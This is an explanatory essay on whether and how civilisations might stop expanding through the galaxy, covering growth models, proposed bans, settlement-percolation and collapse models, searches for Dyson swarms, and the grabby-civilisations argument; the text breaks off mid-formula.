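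In forecasts too, a civilisation's territory can grow without a matching rise in its energy use. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, compare ten scenarios for Earth in 1,000 years. In six of them, people or machines use resources as far out as Neptune or beyond, but only one of the ten uses more energy than a Type I civilisation. In the scenario called "Golden Age", humanity extends from Venus to Neptune while using only about a third more energy than today. The scenarios are constructed stories, so they show that a civilisation could plausibly spread through its solar system with modest energy use, but not how likely that is.

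Sandberg gives the most modest example, a humanity that exists as software and runs on solar panels in the Sahara. Its computers would use quantum dots, tiny structures that can process information by shifting single electrons. A rough calculation makes this believable. Ten billion minds, each running at Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁷ operations a second, would need 10²⁷ operations a second in total. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the minimum power physically required would be about 3 megawatts. Real computers would need far more, but even a million times the minimum would be about a seventh of the world's energy use today. Panels yielding 50 watts per square metre could supply that from less than 1 per cent of the Sahara.

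The estimate holds only while the number of minds stays constant. Software is easy to copy, and if the population grew by 1 per cent a year, the panels in this example would cover the whole desert in about 500 years. In Sandberg's own scenario, the software people soon want more computing power and turn a few other planets into computing centres.

### Optimising instead of expanding

The astronomer Milan Ćirković makes the most developed case against expansion. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star without limit, with a "city-state", which stays compact and tries to use its resources better. He expects advanced civilisations to resemble the city-state.

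His main argument is that people want to spread because natural selection favoured ancestors who had many children and filled every available habitat. A civilisation of software minds would have no genes to pass on and no rivals for food, so the urge should fade. Such a civilisation might prefer to reshape digital worlds rather than physical ones, because it could change digital worlds at will.

He adds that a civilisation spread over light-years suffers delays and noise in its communications, so it cannot compute as a single system as well as a compact one can. A civilisation also has no need to leave when its star dies, because matter falling onto a stellar remnant releases at least ten times as much energy as fusion. Growth at 2.3 per cent a year would exhaust the mass of the Sun in 2,400 years, but the same mass could supply today's energy use for about 10²⁶ years if humanity could convert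 40 per cent of it to energy.

Ćirković also offers moral and political reasons against expansion. Settlers might destroy life on other worlds, and the large forces needed to build an empire could help a tyrant at home. He also argues from history that city-states have been far more common than empires, though he admits this is his weakest evidence.

The argument about motives shows that a desire inherited from biology might disappear. A civilisation could still have reasons to expand that don't depend on biology, such as safety or the usefulness of matter for almost any goal. Selection would also still favour whichever minds copied themselves most.

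He treats Hanson's race for the cosmic commons as nearly absurd, and thinks civilisations would therefore choose another path early on. But rivals can end up in such a race without wanting it. His point about delays is stronger. It gives any single mind or closely connected society a good reason to stay small, though not a reason against its members founding separate societies elsewhere.

Ćirković still expects his city-state to use all the energy of its own planetary system, which would make it a Type II civilisation, using some 10¹³ times as much as humanity uses now. It might bring home resources from nearby systems and would watch the galaxy with tiny probes. Ćirković's *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) describes the compact civilisations of Haqq-Misra and Baum as "possibly slowly expanding".

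### Slow growth is still growth

A civilisation whose growth slows but never stops can still fill a galaxy, because it has billions of years to do so. If its energy use grew by 0.01 per cent a year, it would double about every 7,000 years and, starting from today's level, equal the whole output of the Milky Way after about 550,000 years. At a tenth of that rate, it would take 5.5 million years. To stay below that level for ten billion years, a civilisation would have to keep its average growth under about one part in 180 million a year.

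Even at 0.01 per cent a year, growth would reach the light-speed limit before a civilisation had filled the galaxy. If it used all the starlight in its part of the disc, it would have to expand at light speed once it was 20,000 light-years from home. But settlers could set out before they needed the light. At a steady fifth of light speed, they could reach the far side of the galaxy in about 400,000 years and use its stars later.

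The reply assumes, however, that growth compounds, so that each year's increase is a percentage of a larger total. Growth could instead be by a fixed amount each year. World energy use rose by about 2.6 × 10¹¹ watts in 2025. If it rose by that amount every year for five billion years, it would reach only about one 300,000th of the Sun's output. A civilisation growing this way could continue for the rest of the Sun's life without needing another star.

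Growth compounds when the users of energy multiply, as when colonies found new colonies or software minds copy themselves. If a population stayed the same size and each member wanted slightly more every century, its energy use might never compound. To level off, a civilisation would therefore have to stop its population from multiplying and keep its wants modest, and it would need some way to hold every group to that choice.

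## How enforced limits or failing settlements could stop expansion

To hold every group to a decision to stay at home, a civilisation would have to bind everyone able to launch a self-replicating probe, including the few who most wanted to go. Suppose that N groups could launch one, and that each independently has a chance p of doing so. The chance that at least one leaves is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

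If a million groups each have a one-in-a-million chance, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent. For that to fall to 1 per cent, each group's chance would have to be about one in 100 million.

Groups that share a culture are not fully independent, so the real chance could be lower. But Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, warn against explanations in which a species permanently loses interest in settling nearby stars, and call this the "monocultural fallacy". Unless the species dies out, they see no reason to suppose that all of its settlements would lose the urge for good.

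### How many groups could leave

How many groups a ban must cover depends on what a launch requires. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite a 2012 estimate by Ashworth for a ship carrying 10,000 people at a twentieth of light speed. It would weigh ten million tonnes and need 6.9 × 10²⁴ joules, about six years' energy for a civilisation of 900 billion people spread through its solar system. Hardly any group could build one in secret, so a ban on such ships would be easy to enforce.

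A ban on small probes would be much harder to enforce. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, a fission rocket weighing about 370 grams at launch could slow a 30-gram replicator from a tenth of light speed to a stop. Launching it would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ joules, the output of a one-gigawatt power station over four days. If such a replicator is possible, a town could supply the energy to launch one.

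The ban would also have to keep working. If each group tries to leave with a yearly chance p, and the authorities stop a share q of the attempts, the chance that nobody has got away after t years is

e^(−Np(1 − q)t).

If a million groups each have a one-in-a-million chance of trying to expand in any year, authorities who stop 99.9 per cent of attempts have a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one within 1,000 years. For a 99 per cent chance of stopping every attempt for a million years, their chance of missing any given attempt could be no higher than one in 100 million.

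They might still catch the probes they missed by chasing them. A probe that left ten years ago at a tenth of light speed is one light-year away, and a pursuer at 99 per cent of light speed would reach it in little more than a year, if it could find so small an object. If the probe had left ten years ago at 99 per cent of light speed, it would stay ahead of a pursuer at 99.9 per cent for about 1,100 years.

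### A government strong enough to keep everyone home

An authority that could enforce such a ban would be a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single highest decision-maker. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government, or a self-enforcing moral code shared by everyone.

Hanson gives a reason to expect an enforced limit on expansion in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Human organisations have grown in size and scope throughout history, and he thinks a much stronger world government is likely within centuries. It might use its power to manage economic competition, population growth and the drift of values between generations. Independent colonies would threaten this control, because they could let their populations explode, change their values and outcompete industries at home. They would also lower the status of the central government's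 leaders.

A government that wanted to keep these controls would have to rule its colonies tightly or forbid them. Hanson thinks tight rule would be very hard, since colonists light-years away could not wait for approval from the centre, and including them in its decisions would slow everything down. A single colony that escaped control and kept expanding could undo every success elsewhere, and the danger would grow with the number of colonies, their distance and their technology. He therefore expects such a government to be strongly tempted to ban settlement beyond some manageable distance. The ban would put it at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expanding civilisation, but that might not happen for a billion years, and rulers may care more about nearer problems.

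Fear of the colonies themselves could lead to the same policy. The astronomer Frank Drake suggests that one possible reason no colonists have reached Earth is that civilisations may worry about their colonies attacking them. He finds much in human history to support this worry, but does not know whether human history is a guide to how civilisations behave elsewhere in the galaxy.

Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that no prudent civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because a faulty copy might multiply out of control. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, replies that settling the galaxy takes about 10¹¹ replications, while a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Engineers who set out to prevent errors should do better than evolution.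 This is a good answer to the fear of faulty copies, but it doesn't address a government's fear of healthy colonies with aims of their own.

Hanson explains why a government might want to ban expansion better than he shows that a ban could last. The only civilisations he mentions that might have kept one for millions of years are hypothetical aliens behind UFO reports. A reader commenting on the post points out that thousands of people a year escape from North Korea, even though it has the strictest emigration rules of any country.

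Sandberg also doubts that such control would be desirable. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he accepts that a singleton might usefully stop a civilisation from destroying itself. But he thinks much of the future's value might be lost if the singleton restricted people's autonomy, and most of it might be lost if the singleton's values were even subtly bad.

### A watchman on every probe

Another reader of Hanson's post considers sending a governor and a garrison to each colony, and asks why they would keep obeying a government whose supplies and replacements would take generations to arrive. In August 2026 Forethought proposed instead that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a "nightwatchman", an artificial superintelligence that enforces a short list of rules wherever the probe lands. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects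 people and property and enforces contracts. The idea also appears in the space supplement to AI 2040, a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

The proposal starts from the claim that punishment after the fact cannot work between stars. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia. News from Proxima Centauri takes 17 times as long. If someone conquered the Andromeda galaxy, the Milky Way would learn of it after 2.5 million years, and a force sent in reply would need at least as long to arrive, giving the conqueror at least five million years to prepare. Other galaxies would also have a reason to leave the burden of punishment to somebody else.

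The watchman would therefore have to prevent offences on the spot. Forethought wants it to stop three kinds of harm that one star system could do to the rest, even if no system could conquer another:

- taking resources that belong to others, or breaking rules against wasteful racing;
- destroying everything within reach, for instance by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light;
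- creating suffering on an astronomical scale.

Nobody knows whether vacuum decay can be triggered. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that a civilisation with the most advanced technology possible could trigger it.

The watchman would copy itself along with the settlers. It would keep a decisive advantage in power over everyone else in its star system, monitor heavy industry and any new superintelligence there, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself on board. Very slow craft and craft that could not copy themselves might be exempt. Each copy would do the same at the next star, so if the first probe carries a watchman and no watchman ever fails, every later settlement has one too. The watchman has to be on board from the first dangerous launch, because settlers who left earlier might outrun or overpower one sent after them.

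The whole chain depends on the watchmen almost never failing. For a 99 per cent chance that none fails among the Milky Way's 10¹¹ stars, each would need a less than one in ten trillion chance of failing in its lifetime. Forethought accepts that nobody can build anything so reliable today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about software will eventually make it possible.

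It also raises several objections to its own proposal. The rules might be bad and then stay in force indefinitely. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change could halt moral and social progress, while someone would find a way around rules that were too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought proposes deciding on the rules only after long reflection, even if that delays the first launches. Some rules would also be difficult to write. A reader's comment on *AI 2040 Plan A* notes that, according to the supplement, even an advanced superintelligence might need to think hard about where to draw the line around torture and slavery.

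A flaw shared by all the watchmen could make every settlement fail in the same way. Varied designs would reduce that risk but raise the chance that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault. A single design would then have a 99 per cent chance of working everywhere, while 1,000 independent designs would almost certainly include at least one faulty design and would include about ten on average. A single design is therefore better against vacuum decay, where one failure can destroy everything in reach, but variety is safer against local cruelty because it would limit how many systems went wrong together.

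The last objection is that watchmen would threaten freedom and privacy, since they might have to monitor every large industrial site. Forethought would limit enforcement to galactic-scale harms, and suggests that watchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had permanently separated the galaxies. It would probably oppose its own proposal without a guarantee that watchmen would enforce only these narrow rules. This condition is right, because a machine powerful enough to stop any crime in a star system would also be powerful enough to rule it.

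The proposal is meant to regulate expansion and would not prevent it. But a watchman with one extra rule, that no self-copying probe may leave, could keep a civilisation at home. This would be easier than regulating expansion, because the watchman would guard one star system instead of 100 billion. A civilisation able to build a reliable watchman could therefore stop expanding for as long as it wanted, but its choice to stay home or to regulate its expansion would not bind a civilisation that started elsewhere.

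### Expansion that runs into its own settlements

Expansion could also stop without anyone deciding that it should. In *The Fermi paradox* (1993) and a 1998 journal article, the physicist Geoffrey Landis modelled settlement using percolation, the branch of mathematics that describes how a liquid seeps through a porous material. He assumes that ships can travel only a limited distance. Because messages take years, each colony soon develops its own culture, which becomes a colonising one with probability P and otherwise stays at home. Only colonising societies settle neighbouring star systems.

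A colony with six neighbouring stars was founded from one of them, which leaves five to settle. If P is below one in five, each colonising colony produces on average fewer than one colony that colonises in turn, so expansion must die out. The actual threshold is higher because colonies compete for the same neighbours. On a cubic grid, where every site has six neighbours, it is about 0.31.

Below the threshold, expansion always ends after a finite number of colonies, because societies that don't colonise surround those that do. Well above it, settlement spreads without limit but leaves small empty pockets. Close to it, settled and empty regions can be any size. Landis chose P = 1/3 and about five neighbours, which is near the threshold. Wiley shows a run on a cubic grid at that P in which every colonising colony ended up trapped.

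In *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (2014), other researchers applied the model to the real stars within 40 parsecs (about 130 light-years) of the Sun. They found that large settled regions can coexist with empty ones even when ships have a short range and colonies seldom expand. *Upper limits on the probability of an interstellar civilization arising* (2015) adds that the threshold for the whole galaxy is unknown and that the model leaves out the motion of the stars.

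The empty pockets may not last. Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) describes simulations by Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman in which settlers eventually filled most large pockets. In several runs covering 250,000 years, the largest remaining pocket was only about 30 light-years across.

Landis's barrier also requires stay-at-home colonies to survive and never change their minds. Wiley dropped each assumption in turn. When a colony in the surrounding shell dies, it leaves a gap through which the trapped colonisers can pass. When one changes its mind, it starts expanding from where it is. In his simulations, even a small chance of colonies changing their minds was enough for settlers to reach every site eventually. If each of 1,000 colonies in a shell had a one-in-100,000 chance of changing its mind in any year, one would change its mind about once a century.

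### Colonies that lose interest

Gros (2005), in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, models changes of mind directly, without a map of the stars. Let E be the number of expanding civilisations in a galaxy and S the number of stagnant ones, with each colony counted separately. Then

dE/dt = (g − e₁ − c₁)E + c₂S + b₁

dS/dt = c₁E − (e₂ + c₂)S + b₂,

where g is the rate at which an expanding civilisation founds colonies, e₁ and e₂ are the rates at which expanding and stagnant ones die out, and b₁ and b₂ the rates at which new ones arise independently. An expanding civilisation becomes stagnant at the rate c₁, and a stagnant one starts expanding again at the rate c₂.

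It follows that the population settles at a steady level instead of growing exponentially if

g < e₁ + c₁ × e₂/(e₂ + c₂).

The fraction at the end is the chance that a stagnant civilisation dies before it starts expanding again. Suppose each expanding colony founds one new colony every 1,000 years and loses interest after 500 years on average, and each colony, expanding or stagnant, dies out at a rate of one per 10,000 years. If a stagnant colony revives only once in 100,000 years, the right-hand side is 1.9 per 1,000 years, well above g, which is 1 per 1,000 years, and expansion fails. If it revives once in 5,000 years, the right-hand side falls to 0.77 per 1,000 years, below g, and the colonies multiply without limit.

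Loss of interest therefore stops expansion only if it usually lasts until the colony dies. A stagnant civilisation that survives for millions of years has many chances to start expanding again, so the longer such civilisations last, the weaker this explanation becomes. Gros supports his model, in which expanding colonies lose interest, by noting that human societies change their character considerably within a few thousand years, but this is equally good evidence that stagnant colonies would regain interest.

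Gros allows for exceptional civilisations that never lose interest in expanding, but argues that the number of their colonies would grow only in proportion to time. This is true if none of the colonies inherits their commitment to expansion. A home world that founded one such colony every 1,000 years would have ten million after ten billion years, about one for every 10,000 stars in the Milky Way. But if one colony in 100 inherited the commitment, the number of committed worlds would grow by 1 per cent every 1,000 years. Starting from one, they would outnumber the stars in the galaxy after about 2.5 million years, if ships could travel fast enough. Gros's result depends on no colony ever inheriting the commitment, which is as strong an assumption as the one he questions, that every colony does.

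### Settlements on moving stars

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues add the motion of the stars to the picture, and they allow for many stars that nobody could settle. They call the shortage of good worlds the "Aurora effect", after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which settlers reach a world that looks habitable but cannot live there. The central quantity in their model is

η = fρd³,

where f is the share of stars that settlers could use, ρ the density of stars and d the range of a ship. Near the Sun there are about 0.0023 stars per cubic light-year, so a ship with a range of ten light-years has an η of 2.3 if every star is usable.

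If the stars stood still, settlers could spread freely once η exceeded about 0.88, at which point the fourth-nearest usable star is on average just within range. Below that, gaps would cut them off. But neighbouring stars drift past each other at about 30 kilometres a second, so settlers who wait will eventually find a new star in range. The average wait is

T = 1/(fρπd²v),

where v is the speed of the stars. The table applies both formulas to the Sun's neighbourhood.

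| Share of stars that settlers could use | Range needed if stars stood still | Average wait for a usable star, with a range of ten light-years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7 light-years | none, as others are already in range |
| One in 10 | 16 light-years | 140,000 years |
| One in 100 | 34 light-years | 1.4 million years |

These waits are short compared with the galaxy's age. In the worst case, the fastest stars carry the frontier at about 100 kilometres a second, and it crosses the Milky Way in 300 million years. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated 10,000 moving star systems and found that their formulas predicted the frontier's speed well. Filling the territory behind it takes only 36 doublings, so the galaxy would still have empty usable stars today only if each settlement needed more than about 270 million years to found another. Slow ships and scarce planets alone therefore do not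 stop expansion.

That calculation assumes that settlements last for ever. To see what happens when they do not, suppose each can send out settlers every T₁ years and lasts T₂ years on average. If a share X of all usable stars is already occupied, only 1 − X of its attempts find an empty one. Over its lifetime a settlement therefore founds (1 − X) × T₂/T₁ others. The settled share stops changing when that number is one, which gives

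X = 1 − T₁/T₂.

With T₁ at 10,000 years, settlements that last 40,000 years would occupy three-quarters of the usable stars, and those that last 12,500 years would occupy a fifth. If they last 8,000 years, each founds fewer than one successor on average, even when every neighbouring star is empty, and the share falls to zero. A settlement counts as dead here when it can no longer found new ones, whether its people have died, run out of resources or permanently lost interest.

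Travel time lowers the share further, because a star that settlers are heading for is neither occupied nor free. If the trip takes time t, the corrected share is (T₂ − T₁)/(T₂ + t). By the simple formula, settlements that launch every 20 years and last 2,000 years would occupy 99 per cent of usable stars. With trips of 1,000 years, they would occupy 66 per cent.

In the simulations, some settlements also survived where the formula predicted that all would die out. In one run, settlements lasted 125,000 years on average but needed 210,000 to found another. Clusters survived because some usable stars happened to lie close together, and settlers there could keep reoccupying each other's worlds after a collapse. Expansion can therefore fail across most of a region while a few groups last for a very long time.

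### Collapse without old age

The balance depends on how settlements collapse, and the only evidence about that comes from human societies. Suppose settlements have the constant risk of collapse that Sandberg sees in past societies. A settlement with a half-life of 1,000 years then has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 years, whether it is new or already 5,000 years old. Its average lifetime, T₂, is the half-life divided by ln 2, or about 1,440 years.

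Even a civilisation with good prospects could then die out early through bad luck. If settlements face a constant risk of failure and always have empty stars to expand to, the chance that one settlement starts a line that never dies out is also 1 − T₁/T₂. When settlements last twice as long as they take to found another, half of these lines die out. The lines from ten independent settlements would all die out in only about 1 in 1,000 cases.

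Sandberg, quoted by 80,000 Hours, suggests guarding against bad luck by having backup civilisations, which can resettle a region after one collapses. This works if collapses are independent. If ten settlements each had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in a given century, the chance of all ten collapsing in that century would be 1 in 10²⁰. But a war among them, or a fault in software they all used, could destroy them together.

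The evidence is thin, though. The overall risk of collapse could stay steady even if each society's own risk rises with age, because fragile societies collapse early and leave sturdier ones behind. All past societies also had neighbours on the same planet who could conquer or resettle them, and a lone colony might be much more fragile.

### One lineage that keeps its aim

A strong test of all these limits is a single line of settlements that never loses its aim and can cross any distance. Landis's barrier does not contain it, because settlers with unlimited range cannot be trapped in a neighbourhood. With a range of 100 light-years, η is already 1,000 times higher than with a range of ten, and settlers could spread even if only about one star in 2,600 were usable. Gros's model leaves out such a line, and his reason for ignoring it fails once some of its colonies share its aim.

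The balance between T₁ and T₂ still applies, but less severely. A lineage with unlimited range never has to wait for a star to drift closer, so T₁ shrinks to the time it takes to build and launch a probe. If that takes a century, settlements need to last only a little over a century on average. Wiley adds that probes already in flight can carry on after the society that sent them has died. Settlers could still fail everywhere for a shared physical reason, such as machines that always broke down on long journeys. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also allow that interstellar settlement may be too expensive for anyone, though Ashworth's huge ships are much weaker evidence for this if small replicators can settle other stars.

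A ban enforced from the start could stop the lineage, but only before it left. After that, the home government could not control it, just as it could not control any other distant colony.

The lineage has to arise first, however, and failing settlements make that less likely. Suppose one colony in a million founds a lasting lineage. If expansion stops after 1,000 colonies, the chance that any of them does so is about one in 1,000. If settlements instead occupy 1 per cent of the Milky Way's stars, there are a billion colonies, and about 1,000 of them would found lasting lineages. Collapse close to home could therefore keep a civilisation small for good, but a galaxy-wide population would almost certainly produce a lasting lineage even if it had stopped growing.

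## What the absence of visible civilisations shows

If settlers had begun spreading through the Milky Way early in its history and their descendants had kept going, they would have had time to reach every star, yet nobody seems to have come here. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 took this as evidence that no other technological civilisation has ever arisen in our galaxy.

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), the astronomer David Kipping reconstructs Hart and Tipler's argument. If anyone had launched self-replicating probes that spread aggressively, the probes would have reached the Solar System long ago, and humans would probably never have evolved. Humans did evolve, so nobody launched such probes, and Hart and Tipler infer from this that no civilisation existed to launch them.

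That last inference is the weakest. Suppose each civilisation had a 1 per cent chance of expanding across the galaxy. With 100 past civilisations, the chance that none expanded would be 37 per cent, but with 1,000 it would be about 4 in 100,000. The absence of visitors therefore limits the number of civilisations multiplied by their chance of expanding, but does not show which of the two is small.

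Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983. Besides warning against self-replicating probes, they suggested that expanding civilisations might have bypassed the Solar System on purpose because intelligence was evolving here. That would require every expanding civilisation in the galaxy to follow the same rule. They also suggested that some civilisations might build machines to hunt the probes, but Forgan, whom Kipping cites, later found that such hunters would not greatly reduce the number of probes. Their best point was that settlement might spread unevenly and leave empty regions, although simulations with moving stars suggest that most of these gaps would eventually fill.

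### Dyson swarms around nearby stars

Hart's argument can also guide a search for other civilisations. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* that if he is right, a galaxy should contain either no spacefaring species or a civilisation that fills it, so astronomers should look for galaxies that a civilisation has filled. If he is wrong, the Milky Way may hold many civilisations that each stayed at one star, and astronomers should look for Dyson swarms nearby.

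Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, looked for swarms that catch only part of a star's light, which would leave the star visible but much brighter than normal in the infrared. They began with about five million stars within 1,000 light-years, combining visible-light measurements from the Gaia satellite with infrared ones from the 2MASS survey and the WISE space telescope. WISE had clean detections of about 320,000 of these stars at both 12 and 22 microns, its two longest wavelengths.

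The team compared these stars with 220,745 models of a star surrounded by a swarm. The model swarms had temperatures of 100 to 700 kelvin and caught at least a tenth of the star's light. About 11,000 stars fitted a model well. A neural network then removed stars in dusty clouds, and further checks, ending with inspecting the images by eye, left seven candidates. All seven are M dwarfs, the small, cool type that makes up most of the galaxy's stars.

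WISE has a resolution of only 6 to 12 arcseconds at 12 and 22 microns, so its measurement of a star can include light from a galaxy far behind it. Quasars surrounded by hot dust, a rare type of galaxy, are faint in visible light and bright at those wavelengths, so one behind an ordinary star would look like a swarm.

Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, studied the seven candidates and three similar stars, H, I and J. The stars looked like ordinary M dwarfs, and the team found no clear explanation for the infrared light. Others checked what lay behind the stars. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) reports that the radio source near candidate G is a distant active galaxy. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos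 Dyson Sphere Candidates*, compared each star's position with the centre of its infrared light. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope.

| Candidate | Evidence of a background source |
|---|---|
| A | Radio source nearby; suggestive |
| B | Radio source and shifted infrared position; strong |
| C | Another object 3.5 arcseconds away; strong |
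| D | Galaxy about 1 arcsecond away; explains the infrared light |
| E | Galaxy about 1 arcsecond away; explains the infrared light |
| F | None obvious in archival images |
| G | Active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds away; explains the infrared light |

The Webb images rule out a swarm as the source of the infrared light from D and E, because they show that light coming from a second object. A swarm with the inferred temperature would be too close to its star for Webb to separate the two. Ren and colleagues had found no obvious contamination in the archival images of D, E, F and I. Two of those four turned out to have galaxies behind them, so the archival images are only weak evidence in favour of F and I.

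No strong candidate remains, but the search covered only about one star in 20,000 in the Milky Way. Suazo and colleagues earlier used more than 100 million stars to set upper limits on how common partial swarms are. In the most favourable case, at most about one star in 100,000 could have one, so the galaxy could still contain a million. The searches rule out a Milky Way in which most stars have bright swarms, but not one with thousands of civilisations that each stopped at a single star.

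### Galaxies with missing starlight

Griffith and colleagues used the WISE telescope to search for galaxies full of swarms among the roughly 100,000 that it could see as more than points of light. For each unusually red galaxy, they calculated how much of the starlight a civilisation would have to turn into waste heat to produce the infrared light observed. They ignored the infrared glow of the galaxy's dust, so their figures overstate what any civilisation could be using.

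No galaxy gave off enough heat to suggest that a civilisation was using 85 per cent of its starlight. Fifty gave off enough to be consistent with more than 50 per cent, but Griffith and colleagues presume that these are ordinary galaxies forming stars rapidly. If a search of N galaxies finds no such civilisation, the true share of galaxies containing one is below about 3/N, with 95 per cent confidence. At that confidence level, no more than about one galaxy in 33,000 contains a civilisation that uses 85 per cent of the starlight and gives off heat that WISE can detect.

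Later searches lowered the 85 per cent limit. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) covers about 20,000 galaxies and puts the limit at 1.7 to 2.9 per cent. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that these percentages come from dividing a typical infrared limit by the Milky Way's starlight instead of each galaxy's own. The WISE/CatWISE search also left out the galaxies with the most suspicious infrared colours, which could include the ones it was looking for.

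Curtis and colleagues examined only 129 galaxies, but in far more detail, using brightness measurements in 24 wavelength bands from the ultraviolet to the infrared. They fitted the stars, dust, central black hole and any swarm together. A swarm has to dim the starlight by as much as it adds in the infrared, and dust alone produces a different pattern. They tested the method by adding artificial swarms to the data. In galaxies no longer forming stars, they could detect a swarm that used 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight.

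The light from all 129 galaxies could be explained without a swarm. Curtis and colleagues conclude that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms using a quarter of their starlight. This limit is much weaker than the larger survey's, but it applies to civilisations that use a far smaller share of their galaxy's starlight.

These searches could miss a civilisation that gives off its heat at a very low temperature. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that civilisations short of building material would have fairly warm swarms, while those trying to make their energy last would have much colder ones. By Dyson's formula, a swarm around the Sun at 10 kelvin would have to be about 770 times as wide as the one he proposed, with about 600,000 times the surface area. It would shine at wavelengths more than ten times longer than any WISE could detect.

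Missing starlight is harder to hide than waste heat. Astronomers can predict how bright a disc-shaped galaxy should be from how fast it rotates. *Extragalactic SETI* (2015) describes a search for galaxies at most a quarter as bright as predicted. The search found 11, none of them a strong candidate, which suggests that at most about 0.3 per cent of disc galaxies contain a civilisation using most of the galaxy's starlight. Curtis and colleagues cite a 2016 search by Brian Lacki for the extreme case, a galaxy completely enclosed and giving off heat just above the temperature of the background radiation. Lacki found no example among about three million galaxies.

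These limits are most informative about civilisations that fill their own galaxy and stop. A civilisation that kept going would have reached other galaxies too. If it had filled a galaxy 100 million light-years away and then spread at half the speed of light, its settlers would have arrived here within 200 million years. The absence of settlers here therefore rules out most nearby civilisations that began spreading between galaxies long ago, whether or not their waste heat is detectable.

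### Filling the universe

Tipler suggested that expanders would have filled most of the universe by now, but he never did the calculation with cosmic expansion included. Olson did so in his 2015 model of growing bubbles, in which he worked out how much of space would be filled at any date, how many expanding regions we should expect to see and how large they would look. Kipping reduces the problem to three quantities: how often an expander appears in a galaxy, how fast it spreads and the earliest date at which one could appear. The share of galaxies that expanders have reached by now is

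f = 1 − e^(−kλ),

where λ is the rate at which expanders appear and k combines their speed with the time available.

A few expanding civilisations could fill the universe. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, they would have taken half of all galaxies by now if one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. At close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. At either speed, ten times as many expanding civilisations would leave only one galaxy in 1,000 free.

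Observers like us can arise only in regions that expanders have not reached, so we would find ourselves in an empty region even if such regions were very scarce. The absence of visible expanders therefore does not by itself show that they are rare. Whether our existence is evidence against a nearly full universe depends on how we should reason from the fact that we are observers at all, which philosophers call anthropic reasoning.

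Kipping compares two rules. One is to think of yourself as a random pick from the observers who actually exist. On that rule, finding ourselves in an unfilled region is little evidence about how full the universe is. The other is to favour theories on which more observers like us exist. If life arises more often wherever expanders do, the number of such observers is proportional to

λe^(−kλ),

which is greatest when kλ is 1 and expanders have reached 63 per cent of galaxies. If expanders are rarer than that, so are observers, and if they are more common, they leave observers too little room. Kipping accepts that nobody has a settled theory of anthropic reasoning, so the 63 per cent is a consequence of choosing that rule.

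### The grabby model

Hanson and colleagues start from a puzzle about our date. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that life on a planet has to pass a series of hard steps before it produces a civilisation, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. If step i takes a_i years on average, the chance of completing all n steps within a much shorter time T is approximately

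Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ).

The chance rises with the nth power of the time available, where n is the number of steps. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Cancer researchers use the same model, because a cell usually has to acquire several unlikely mutations before it becomes cancerous.

The number of hard steps can be estimated from Earth's history. On planets that complete them all, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, even if some are much harder than others. Life may have appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and about 1.1 billion of Earth's 5.4 billion habitable years may remain. The first interval suggests about 12 steps and the second about 4. Hanson and colleagues use 6 and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

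About 95 per cent of stars will outlive the Sun, and some will last 2,000 times as long. If their planets stay habitable, the power law implies that nearly all civilisations will appear long after ours. With six steps, humanity would be among the earliest 11 per cent even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. If planets can stay habitable for a trillion years, we would be among the earliest 1 per cent.

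Hanson and colleagues' explanation is that grabby civilisations will fill the universe, after which no new civilisation can arise in empty space. Any civilisation that finds itself in an empty universe must therefore have appeared early, whatever kind of planet it evolved on.

The model of grabby civilisations has three parameters. The power n comes from Earth's history. The timescale, which sets how often grabby civilisations are born, comes from treating our date as a typical birth date for one. The expansion speed comes from the fact that astronomers see no such civilisations.

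The speed matters because light from an expander arrives before its settlers do. If the expander starts at distance d and spreads at speed s, it is visible without having arrived for a time of

d/s − d/c,

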